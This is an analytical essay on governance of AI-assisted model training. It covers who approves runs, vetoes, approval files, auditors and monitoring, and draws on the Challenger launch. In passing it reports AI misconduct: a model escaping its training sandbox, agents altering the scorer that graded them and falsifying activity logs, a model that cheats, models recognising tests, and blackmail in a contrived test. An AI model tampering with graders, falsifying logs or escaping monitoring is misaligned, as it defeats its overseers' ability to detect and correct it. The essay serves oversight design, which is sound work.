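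Pachocki holds one of the vetoes as chief scientist. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A reviewer with that view could approve or refuse the same run, depending on how urgent the defences seemed.

### Automatic pauses and suspended approvals

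If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within its deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. This is a sensible default because the run still pauses if everyone misses an alert overnight.

It would not have stopped the run on 20 September, however, because somebody began reviewing that alert after three minutes, almost certainly within the deadline for acknowledging it. The long delay came afterwards, while people tried to work out whether the run should stop. A better rule would pause the run unless a named person records a reason for letting it continue, perhaps within ten minutes. This would cause more unnecessary pauses, but they would be short if the reason for continuing was obvious.

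Approval can also lapse while a run is under way. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run. The gap in the September sandbox would qualify, as would the discovery in week three that the faster grader ignores what the model did. To pause the right runs, OpenAI needs to know which ones depend on the sandbox or the grader, and this is much easier to look up if the safety case lists its assumptions one by one.

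### Tracing a misaligned model's work

The rule most directly relevant to successors covers models found to be misaligned. OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to identify all of such a model's downstream uses, so that it can remove the influence of the model's outputs where necessary. 凤凰网's article gives data generation and grading as examples of these uses.

Suppose the company discovers in November that model A, in use since June, grades answers too highly when they flatter the reader. Over the summer, A wrote practice problems for model B and graded part of its reinforcement learning. B has since written training data for model C. A search for A's outputs would lead to B but not C, because A never worked on C. Yet B may have learned to flatter, and C may have learned it from B. To find every downstream use, investigators have to trace A's influence through each later model.

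Removing A's influence is harder than finding it. The company can delete A's practice problems before the next run, but it can't delete A's grades from B, because training has already turned them into changes in B's parameters. If A began grading at step 2,000 of a 10,000-step run, the safest remedy is to go back to the copy of B saved at step 2,000 and repeat the other 80% of the run with a different grader. If the company has no clear record of when A began, it has to repeat the whole run, so good records could save a lot of computing power.

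The rule tracks outputs by their source, which is the right approach because hostile traits have passed between models through lists of ordinary-looking numbers. Once A is under suspicion, rereading its practice problems would reveal little, so the company needs a list of where they went. The tamper-proof records would help, but a record of what A wrote doesn't show whether an engineer later copied it into another dataset or a second model paraphrased it. The company would also need to record each dataset's sources and each run's datasets and graders.

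OpenAI decided not to continue training the model that escaped in September, even though the scoring had correctly penalised the escape, and planned a new run instead. Starting again replaces the compromised model but would not remove any data it had written for other projects.

As a control on successor models, the rule takes effect late, only after someone has noticed a fault. It does not require anyone to approve A as a grader in June. But the same records could support that earlier decision, since approvers who can see which models wrote the data and the graders for a planned run can ask what the company knows about each one.

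### What was working by November

OpenAI described its return to training on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved training and testing into offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. It reported findings about escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate whatever runs on them), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be separate. The September safety case had ruled out at least one of these by assumption.

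*Control Room*, which OpenAI published on 9 November, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during training. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. In September, by contrast, the automatic stop failed and the run continued.

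*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the ones that apply to training: models train without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. The automatic stop fixes more of the September problem than Control Room's 35-second limit does, because nobody has to decide to intervene. The 35 seconds are counted from that decision, which took two and a half hours in September.

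These are all technical measures. It is much less clear whether anyone wrote a dissenting report before training resumed, or whether any leader has used a veto. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into effect and expected to revise them over the following weeks. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that by early September OpenAI had added another approval point, a mandatory alignment evaluation before Astra could go into wider internal use. This fills part of a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which does not restrict internal use of a model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement.

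凤凰网's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) reports OpenAI's August estimate that the monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitored, though this varied a lot between tasks. Some of that power goes to classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything odd to an automated investigator, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model's attempts take up 60% of the computing in a reinforcement learning run, monitoring all of them would add about 12% to the total. A company that expects each generation of models to be far cheaper to train than the last can probably afford that. Zinner quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying he would not be surprised if proper testing raised the computing needed to develop a model tenfold.

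### No stated pass mark

As 卜 describes them, the guidelines set out what a safety case should discuss but not how safe a run has to be. For example, they say monitoring should miss very little but don't give a figure. If a model makes 1,000 serious attempts to break its limits during a run, a monitor that catches 99% misses 10 and one that catches 95% misses 50. A training team could call either detection rate high, and the leaders could approve either.

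Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will do something its developers have never seen, and a made-up figure could give false comfort, so OpenAI has a fair excuse for not setting one. (OpenAI's later proposal for industry-wide thresholds also leaves open how a company would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).) But parts of a safety case can be measured now. The company could require that the monitor catch a set share of planted escape attempts, that every test shutdown succeed, and that a red team fail to get out after a minimum amount of effort. Failing any of these would block the run, whatever the leaders thought of the rest of the safety case. Without such minimums, a team under pressure can lower the standard a little each time without breaking a rule.

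### Employees judging their own company

Critics have mostly focused on who decides. Zinner asks whether a company that has just lost control of a model should alone decide when it may try again. The columnist Ezra Klein wants companies to demonstrate that self-improving AI is safe before they pursue it. Huang trusts companies more and regards escapes as ordinary engineering problems, but he too welcomes outside auditors. Zinner considers it unresolved whether auditors would see the evidence before the company decides or only afterwards.

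The guidelines open the safety case to internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check its claims. In 卜's account, neither the oversight bodies nor the auditors have a veto, and an auditor who finds a serious flaw a month into a run has to persuade the people who approved it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, had already objected that, after only partial repairs, employees decided how quickly to resume work with the models involved in the July incident. It argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for such decisions, because the company made commitments about them to state attorneys general.

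David Robinson's criticism is harder to address with a new procedure because he blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which is true but does not address his complaint about culture.

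The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson particularly objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. OpenAI took the same approach to the guidelines, which it wrote after two incidents and published unfinished. Revising a procedure in use is normal, but the culture Robinson describes would leave very little time to write a dissenting report.

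## Who should sign and who can refuse

A dissenting report changes nothing unless someone who reads it can refuse and is willing to. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) defines control as a person's ability to notice that something is seriously wrong, argue against going ahead, halt the system and undo what it has done. The person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. Few people at an AI company meet all of these conditions, because those who can spot a fault in training code usually want the training to go ahead, and those with no stake in the training have usually never seen the code.

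### From the research lead to the government

The research lead knows the most about the work. If told that the faster grader in the hypothetical case reads only a model's closing summary, the lead would see the problem at once and could answer within the hour. But the lead also wants the time that the faster grader saves. OpenAI's plan to count safety in managers' performance reviews helps a little, though a lead is sure to get credit for finishing a model and will be blamed for a fault only if someone finds it. The lead's signature is therefore much more useful as confirmation that the approval file is complete than as a judgement that the work should go ahead.

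A safety officer can be nearly as well informed and has no training deadline to meet, but much depends on whom the officer reports to. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval. They point to NASA, where a separate team checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. That team has its own experts, managers and budget, because independence in only one of these isn't enough. A safety officer who reports to the head of research has the expertise but lacks separate management and a separate budget.

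The team around the officer may not last either. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives one argument for the split, which is that people can come to file warnings with a central risk team instead of acting on them. That is a fair point, but risk staff who move into research teams may end up working for the managers responsible for the schedule.

An internal advisory group can pool knowledge that no single officer has, such as expertise in hacking, biology and reinforcement learning. But it takes longer to convene, and nobody in particular is to blame when it gets something wrong. This is why Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named person to own each decision and won't accept a committee or a job title. The chief executive is an obvious choice because they can act immediately and have nobody to pass the decision to. But chief executives work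 from summaries and feel the pressure from investors and rivals more than anyone else. They could also decide on only a handful of the contributions that AI makes at a large company each month.

People further from the research are more independent but know less about it. A board committee can usually hold the chief executive to account, but its members work part-time and see mainly what management sends them. The members of an independent trust have even less reason to favour a launch, but they rely on the same briefings. A government body is the only candidate that could also bind competitors, which would remove the best excuse for approving a doubtful run. It would need staff who can assess a training plan within days, and the willingness to use its powers. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and was worried about the bank for years, but it never used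 its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Legal liability does little to single out one of these people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code of practice. An investigator would still have to find out who read the approval file. A company that wants personal responsibility has to create it by recording who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided.

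Approvers also have to be judged on their decisions, not on the outcomes. An approver who is blamed for every bad result will soon refuse anything difficult, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Under the scheme that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the record protects someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not someone who overrode a warning without giving a written reason.

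No candidate signer is good at everything, so splitting the job makes sense. For a change to a grader, the research lead could vouch for the file, and a safety officer who reports to a different manager could refuse the change within a day. For a large training run, the chief executive should sign as well. The board committee should get the full file when the chief executive does, instead of a summary afterwards, and should hear about any overridden refusal before the run starts.

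### Decision rights at three companies

The three leading companies all leave the main decision inside the company, but differ in who can interfere with it.

| Company | Recommends | Decides | Oversees | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 of its policy (2025) | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust, through briefings and outside reviews | The board; the Trust only indirectly, through the directors it elects |
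| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Safety and Security Committee | The board can reverse a decision; the committee can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who assess the model and plan the response | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council (February 2025) | The AGI Safety Council, through periodic reviews | No separate body named |

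Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of the company's directors. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. The power to approve reviewers is the most useful of these because it stops the company from picking a lenient one. But by the time a reviewer receives a Risk Report, the model it describes may already have written much of its successor's training code. None of the three powers lets the Trust stop a training run. The Trust could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take far too long to fix a bad grader.

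OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to the work, but it is weaker than its name suggests. In an appendix to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who objected too often might not get another term. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* adds that the members are OpenAI staff and that the framework does not name them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them also run the projects they assess.

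Under this arrangement the chief executive makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. But the training guidelines of September 2026 give a veto to each of three senior leaders. It is unclear which rule applies if the chief scientist refuses a run and the chief executive wants to proceed. If the chief executive can overrule the refusal, the veto is only a strong recommendation. OpenAI could settle this in its rewrite of the framework. According to the company in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework dates back to 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

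Ordinary employees don't appear in the table, though an engineer is often the first to notice a fault. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and, since early 2026, a way to ask informally whether something breaks its rules. OpenAI's staff can raise concerns and can request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. These channels let staff report a problem while the work continues. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the whole line, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could do the same for training runs with little disruption by letting any member of the team pause a run for, say, two hours while a safety officer checks it.

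### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than any other oversight body in the table. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Delaware's attorney general let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on terms that allowed the committee to require safety measures. These could include halting a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release (Delaware News, 2025). The company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions.

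The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays many other times. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, finds it encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat an unused and untested power to stop as a mere claim, and by that standard the committee's power is real.

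Its knowledge and independence are less certain. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so all the others were overseeing a board they sat on. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government, so the committee now has a member who could find flaws in a safety case for a training run. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, which also seems to meet a requirement in the restructuring terms for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit board.

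For successor models, the larger problem is that the committee's power is best defined for releases. By the time a model is ready for release, it has finished training and may have spent months working on its successor. The terms also let the committee review how OpenAI develops models, but it is hard to know whether the committee could halt a training run because OpenAI hasn't published what counts as a safety and security decision.

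The weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face show how early important decisions can be made. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It is unknown whether the committee heard about any of this. Its power to halt a release did not help, because a few responders made the decision during an ordinary working week. A rule requiring staff to report any suspected escape to a named safety officer would probably have helped more.

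### An oversight board and three lines of defence

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, would give the people who check the work a permanent place in the company. Stix and her colleagues were concerned that companies would use their most advanced models internally with hardly any governance. One of their worries was that a misaligned model could work on AI research and pass its faults on to later models. They propose a technical team that controls and monitors how staff use a model internally, overseen by a board with a wider range of expertise.

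In the grader case, the technical team could refuse the agent access to grading code until somebody had approved the change. The oversight board would decide in advance which kinds of work need such approval. People who understand the technical details would then handle them, while people with less to gain from speed would set the policy. However, the board would depend on the team for information, and a board that meets monthly could fall well behind agents that do two years' work in two weeks. The board would need the right to see the access logs directly.

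In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett of GovAI adapts a much older design that banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. Research and product teams own the risks of what they build. Separate risk and compliance staff help and challenge them. Internal auditors, who report to the board of directors, not management, check whether everyone else is doing their job. Schuett argues that this structure would expose gaps that every team assumes another team has covered, and would give directors a source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive.

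An auditor would review decisions like the one about the faster grader afterwards, rather than approve or refuse them. Three months later, the auditor might pull the files for 20 grader changes and find that 15 gave an agreement rate but included none of the cases where the graders disagreed. That would be too late for the run, but it would uncover a habit that could spoil many other runs. None of the companies' arrangements in the table has an obvious equivalent to this auditor, since their boards mostly hear from the people whose decisions they oversee.

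The "three lines of defence" model has a poor record in banking, one of the industries that adopted it most widely. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security before the financial crisis. The Commission found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. AI safety staff could easily face the same problem, which is a good reason to give at least one of them a veto.

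### Vetoes and majority votes

Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of serious flaws in proposed training runs and wrongly object to 5% of sound runs. If any one of them can refuse, a serious flaw gets through only when all three miss it. If they miss flaws independently, the chance of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

Reviewers at the same company read the same approval file, so they are not really independent. If the file omits the flaw in 30% of cases, all three will miss it in those cases, however careful they are. If they also all miss it in 6.4% of the remaining cases, the overall chance of missing it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064, or about 34.5%.

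| Rule | Misses a flaw when the file is complete | Misses a flaw when the file omits it 30% of the time | Refuses a sound run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 58% | 5% |
| Two of three must refuse | 35.2% | 54.6% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three can refuse | 6.4% | 34.5% | 14.3% |

A majority vote catches hardly more flaws than one reviewer alone, but it almost never blocks sound work. If each of three reviewers has a veto, the chance of blocking sound work rises to 14.3% (1 − 0.95³).

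The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed runs have a serious flaw, and the file omits the flaw 30% of the time. Vetoes would stop about two more flawed runs than a majority vote would, but would also needlessly refuse about 12 more sound ones. Vetoes are therefore worth having if letting one flawed run through does more harm than about six needless refusals. This seems likely for a large training run, since a refusal might delay work by a few days, while a bad grader might mean repeating most of the run. It is probably not true for small changes to a kernel, where one reviewer would be enough.

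Adding reviewers is a poor way to improve these numbers. A fourth reviewer with a veto would lower the chance of missing a flaw only from 34.5% to 31.8%, and would raise needless refusals to 18.5%. If the company instead halved the omissions in its approval files, three reviewers would miss 20.4% of flaws, with no extra refusals.

All of this assumes that reviewers who notice a flaw will refuse. If pressure keeps each of them quiet about half the flaws they notice, each reviewer's effective catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, and three reviewers with vetoes miss 34.3% of flaws even when the file is complete. Asking for written opinions before the reviewers meet would help, because an objection is harder to drop once it is written down.

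### The Challenger launch

Before a NASA rocket launch, the launch director asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Despite these vetoes, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 against the advice of the engineers who knew its boosters best, and all seven people on board died.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, warned that the rubber seals in the joints might fail in the cold. The company recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of its coldest previous flight. NASA's booster managers objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's people asked for a break to talk privately, and a senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and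 put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so another executive signed in Utah and faxed the approval.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation. Their power to veto the launch was useless because someone lower down had already turned a refusal into an approval.

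The file was also incomplete, because the engineers' charts compared only the flights on which seals had shown damage. Among those flights, temperature did not seem to matter much. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that seals had shown damage on only three of 20 flights in warmer weather, but on all four in colder weather. The data for this comparison were available that night and might have won the argument, but nobody had put them together.

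Schedule pressure is only part of the explanation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had not knowingly broken their rules, but had gradually come to accept damage to the seals after seeing it on successful flights over several years. An AI company that keeps finding minor cheating in its training runs, and keeps releasing models that seem fine, could come to accept the cheating in the same way.

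Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar of AI safety cases. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to continue. Companies may then carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Westover's concern is serious, because Thiokol's engineers had a specific temperature to cite and were still overruled.

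The Challenger case supports protecting refusals as well as improving evidence. A company could require that only the person who refused may withdraw the refusal, and that the original objection goes to the final decision-maker even if it is withdrawn. Under those rules, McDonald's refusal and the recommendation not to launch below 53°F would both have reached the people who ordered the launch.

### Whether an AI system may approve

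An AI reviewer has no career to protect and can read every line of a change at any hour. It already judges single actions better than people do, at least in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. A company can reasonably let an AI reviewer approve routine steps within limits that people have set.

It is harder to judge whether a model would make a material contribution. Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Suppose a model with that catch rate joins the three reviewers. If it reads only the approval file, the chance of missing a flaw falls from 34.5% to 33%. If it reads all the code and data, so that omissions from the file don't affect it, the chance falls to 23%. The model would therefore be most useful for finding what the file leaves out. A one-third catch rate is optimistic here, since bugs that broke a website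 are probably easier to find than a grader that quietly rewards false reports.

The model may also be biased towards the work it reviews. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with this bias would be a poor judge between its own grader and a slower, more accurate one written by a person. A reviewing model from another developer might be less biased, but the company would have to show its training code to a competitor's model.

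There is also a more direct danger that agents could tamper with an AI reviewer running on the same systems, and its approval would still look normal. The agents in the July incident altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to a United Nations panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. An AI reviewer also faces no consequences for approving, so it can't own the decision in the sense that Rosenbacke and colleagues mean.

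These problems matter much less if the AI reviewer can refuse but cannot approve. A mistaken objection takes a person some time to look into, and the three human reviewers can still catch a fault the AI misses, as long as they don't take its silence as a sign that the change is safe. They should probably write their own opinions before they see the model's. Changes to the AI reviewer itself also need approval, like any other change to a safety test, because an engineer tired of its objections could make it less sensitive with a small edit to its instructions.

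## What approvers need to know

Approvers can judge a piece of work only by the information they have, however many of them can refuse it. The scientists who met in Beijing asked for explicit human approval but did not specify what the human should know. A year later, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum and eleven others addressed the problem in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They noted that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear" and, after a two-day workshop with 20 experts, made four recommendations.

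By the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, the company should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models and how it establishes that they are safe
- have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs

By the time agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, it should also:

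- quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or worsens
- have security strong enough to stop people and AI systems from stealing its critical software

The first recommendation matters most for approvals. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand how their models are made, not just know the facts. For example, an approver who understands a new grader can explain why it disagrees with another grader 2% of the time, beyond knowing that the two agree 98% of the time. A company could test this understanding by asking approvers to explain, without consulting the file, what the AI changed, what could go wrong and what evidence would change their minds.

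Deciding when these precautions are due is harder. A company reaches the first threshold when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff would halve output, the company reaches that threshold roughly when AI doubles what the staff produce. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026, which would put the company past the threshold, but Redwood Research guessed at the time that the gain was about 1.55 times, which would leave it short. The answer depends on a staff survey, which is often weak evidence.

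### The AI's part in the work

The approval file should start with what the AI did and at which stage, because this determines whether the work needs approval and from whom. "Claude helped with the grader" could mean it renamed a variable or chose what the grader reads. The file should therefore separate what people specified from what the AI decided on its own.

The original prompt is a good guide to what approvers need to know, because the less it specifies, the more the model has to decide. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. That left Sol to make more of the decisions, perhaps including which data to use and when to stop. An approver who saw only "AI-assisted training of Luna" would not know about any of those decisions.

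Staff can also give the AI too much credit. When Anthropic followed up early claims that Claude Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. An entry that overstates the AI's role may send harmless work to busy senior people and obscure who can best explain the method.

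The next entry gives the exact model version and lists its known faults, so that approvers can decide whether to trust it with this job. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged in Sol's system card that the model sometimes cheats. This matters far more if Sol is running an experiment and reporting the score than if it is tidying documentation.

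The newest model will often have the shortest list of known faults because people have used it least, and it is also the model that researchers most want to use. The file should state how long the model has been in use and which tests it has been through, so that approvers do not mistake a short list for evidence that the model has few faults.

### Checks, forecasts and test results

Approvers need to know what people have already checked in order to decide whether to ask for more checks. An entry such as "Reviewed by two engineers" is nearly useless, since it could describe a glance or a week's work. A useful entry gives the reviewers' names, the time they spent, what they opened and how they chose it.

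A clean result also shows less when the sample is small. If a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen records and finds no faults, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Fifty clean records are compatible with a fault rate of 6%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. In the hypothetical case, where the new grader goes wrong on 2% of attempts, a reviewer would have to read 149 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad score. Reading only the attempts on which the new and old graders disagree, as a dissenter could, is quicker but requires an old grader.

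The team should also forecast what the successor will be able to do. Approvers need the forecast to judge which safeguards and tests must be ready before training ends, and whether the model might cross a capability threshold during training. The team has an incentive to overstate the gain to help justify the computing budget, or to understate it to avoid extra safeguards. It is better to give a range than a single figure, and to set a level of ability at which the run stops for fresh approval. The company can then compare forecasts with how the models turned out. If three of a team's last ten models came out above its 90% ranges, when about one in twenty should, its next range is probably too low as well.

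Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how well a model does useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

Approvers are likely to trust test results more than any other entry, but these results can mislead. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A model that scores 99% may be barely able to do the job or far beyond it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the blog rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.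 In the risk report itself, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A team can also report results selectively without writing anything false. Suppose a model passes a safety test 30% of the time. If the team runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and after a single pass the team could truthfully write "the model passed". The entry should list every test the team ran, the number of attempts at each, and every result.

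### Incidents, objections and reversal

An open incident may be a reason to wait, or to attach a condition such as cutting off an agent's network access. But the list of open incidents includes only those the company has detected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers, and raised an earlier estimate of chemical and biological risk as a result. Any file the company prepared during those months would have omitted the gap, and everyone who signed it would have signed in good faith. A file that reports "no open incidents" should therefore include the date and result of the last exercise that tested whether the company would notice one.

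Dissent helps approvers decide what to examine first. OpenAI's guidelines require a dissenting report for large reinforcement learning runs, but for smaller changes a paragraph might be enough, as long as the objector writes it. People who summarize objections to their own work tend to soften them, for example by turning "this rewards lying" into "some concerns about edge cases". An empty entry may mean that nobody objected or that the team didn't ask anyone likely to object, so the file should name the people the team asked. Objectors who raise many points should rank them, or approvers may miss the serious one.

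The last entry describes how the company could undo the work. Approvers can reasonably accept more doubt about a change that takes an hour to reverse than about one that would take a month of retraining to reverse. Teams may be too optimistic about reversal because they assume that deleting bad data will completely fix the problem, when it often won't.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model, the teacher. A version of Gemini trained only with SFT was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team traced both behaviours largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the behaviour,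 but dropping those prompts from the data did not. Perhaps the model learns something better from the replacement answers, whereas after deletion it still learns from everything else the old teacher wrote. The team still doesn't know which features of the data pass on the behaviour despite filtering.

A plan to "filter out the affected data" is weak. A stronger plan would specify a saved copy of the model from before the change, a different source for the data, and the cost of repeating the training. Someone should also have tried restoring the saved copy.

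### Indicators for the file

Approvers can learn little from a single request about whether a company's oversight is keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that could help them judge this. Its central idea is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to review, or narrow it by giving researchers better tools and more time.

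| Indicator | How a company would compute it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in major decisions | Ask the people involved whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation they adopted | Whether the decision was good; staff may also play down AI's role |
| Defects in AI work | Find the share of sampled AI outputs with defects, by level of human review, and the time until discovery | Defects that nobody has found |
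| Detection of planted sabotage | Tell a model to sabotage a copy of the research environment and count the share of attempts that oversight catches | Whether a model would try this unprompted |
| Real subversion incidents | Count attempts to subvert actual research and rate their severity | Attempts that escaped notice |
| Compute efficiency | Measure the yearly fall in computing needed for a fixed score | Whether AI caused the fall, or how high scores could go |
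| Capital share | Divide computing costs for research by all research spending, then multiply by 100 | Whether automation, larger training runs or chip prices caused a rise |
| Permission list | Record what agents may do and how much human review each action needs | Whether people follow the rules |

The decision survey is the easiest to add to an approval process, and Chan and colleagues suggest building it into the sign-off for training runs. Approvers would then find out, before they decided, if the AI that wrote the grader had also drafted the memo recommending that grader.

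Defect rates are hard to compare when some code is reviewed more closely than the rest. Suppose a company finds defects in 8% of the AI-written code that people reviewed closely and 3% of the code they barely looked at. Reviewers may find more defects when they look harder, or the company may reserve close review for difficult code. For a fairer comparison, the company could take a random sample from each group and inspect both with the same thoroughness.

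Some indicators are more useful together. If monitoring catches 80% of planted sabotage and 12 real attempts in a quarter, a first estimate of the total number of real attempts is 12/0.8, or 15. If real attempts are subtler and monitoring catches only 40% of them, there were about 30. An approver should see both estimates, because planted attempts are only a guess at what real ones look like.

Chan and colleagues point out that many of these figures describe automation that has already happened. They are therefore better suited to renewing a standing permission, where the past six months are the relevant evidence, than to predicting the effect of one new grader.

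### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed the argument that spring.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Because that answer covered estimates of both 1% and 49%, sixteen such answers could not have established that the risk was very low.

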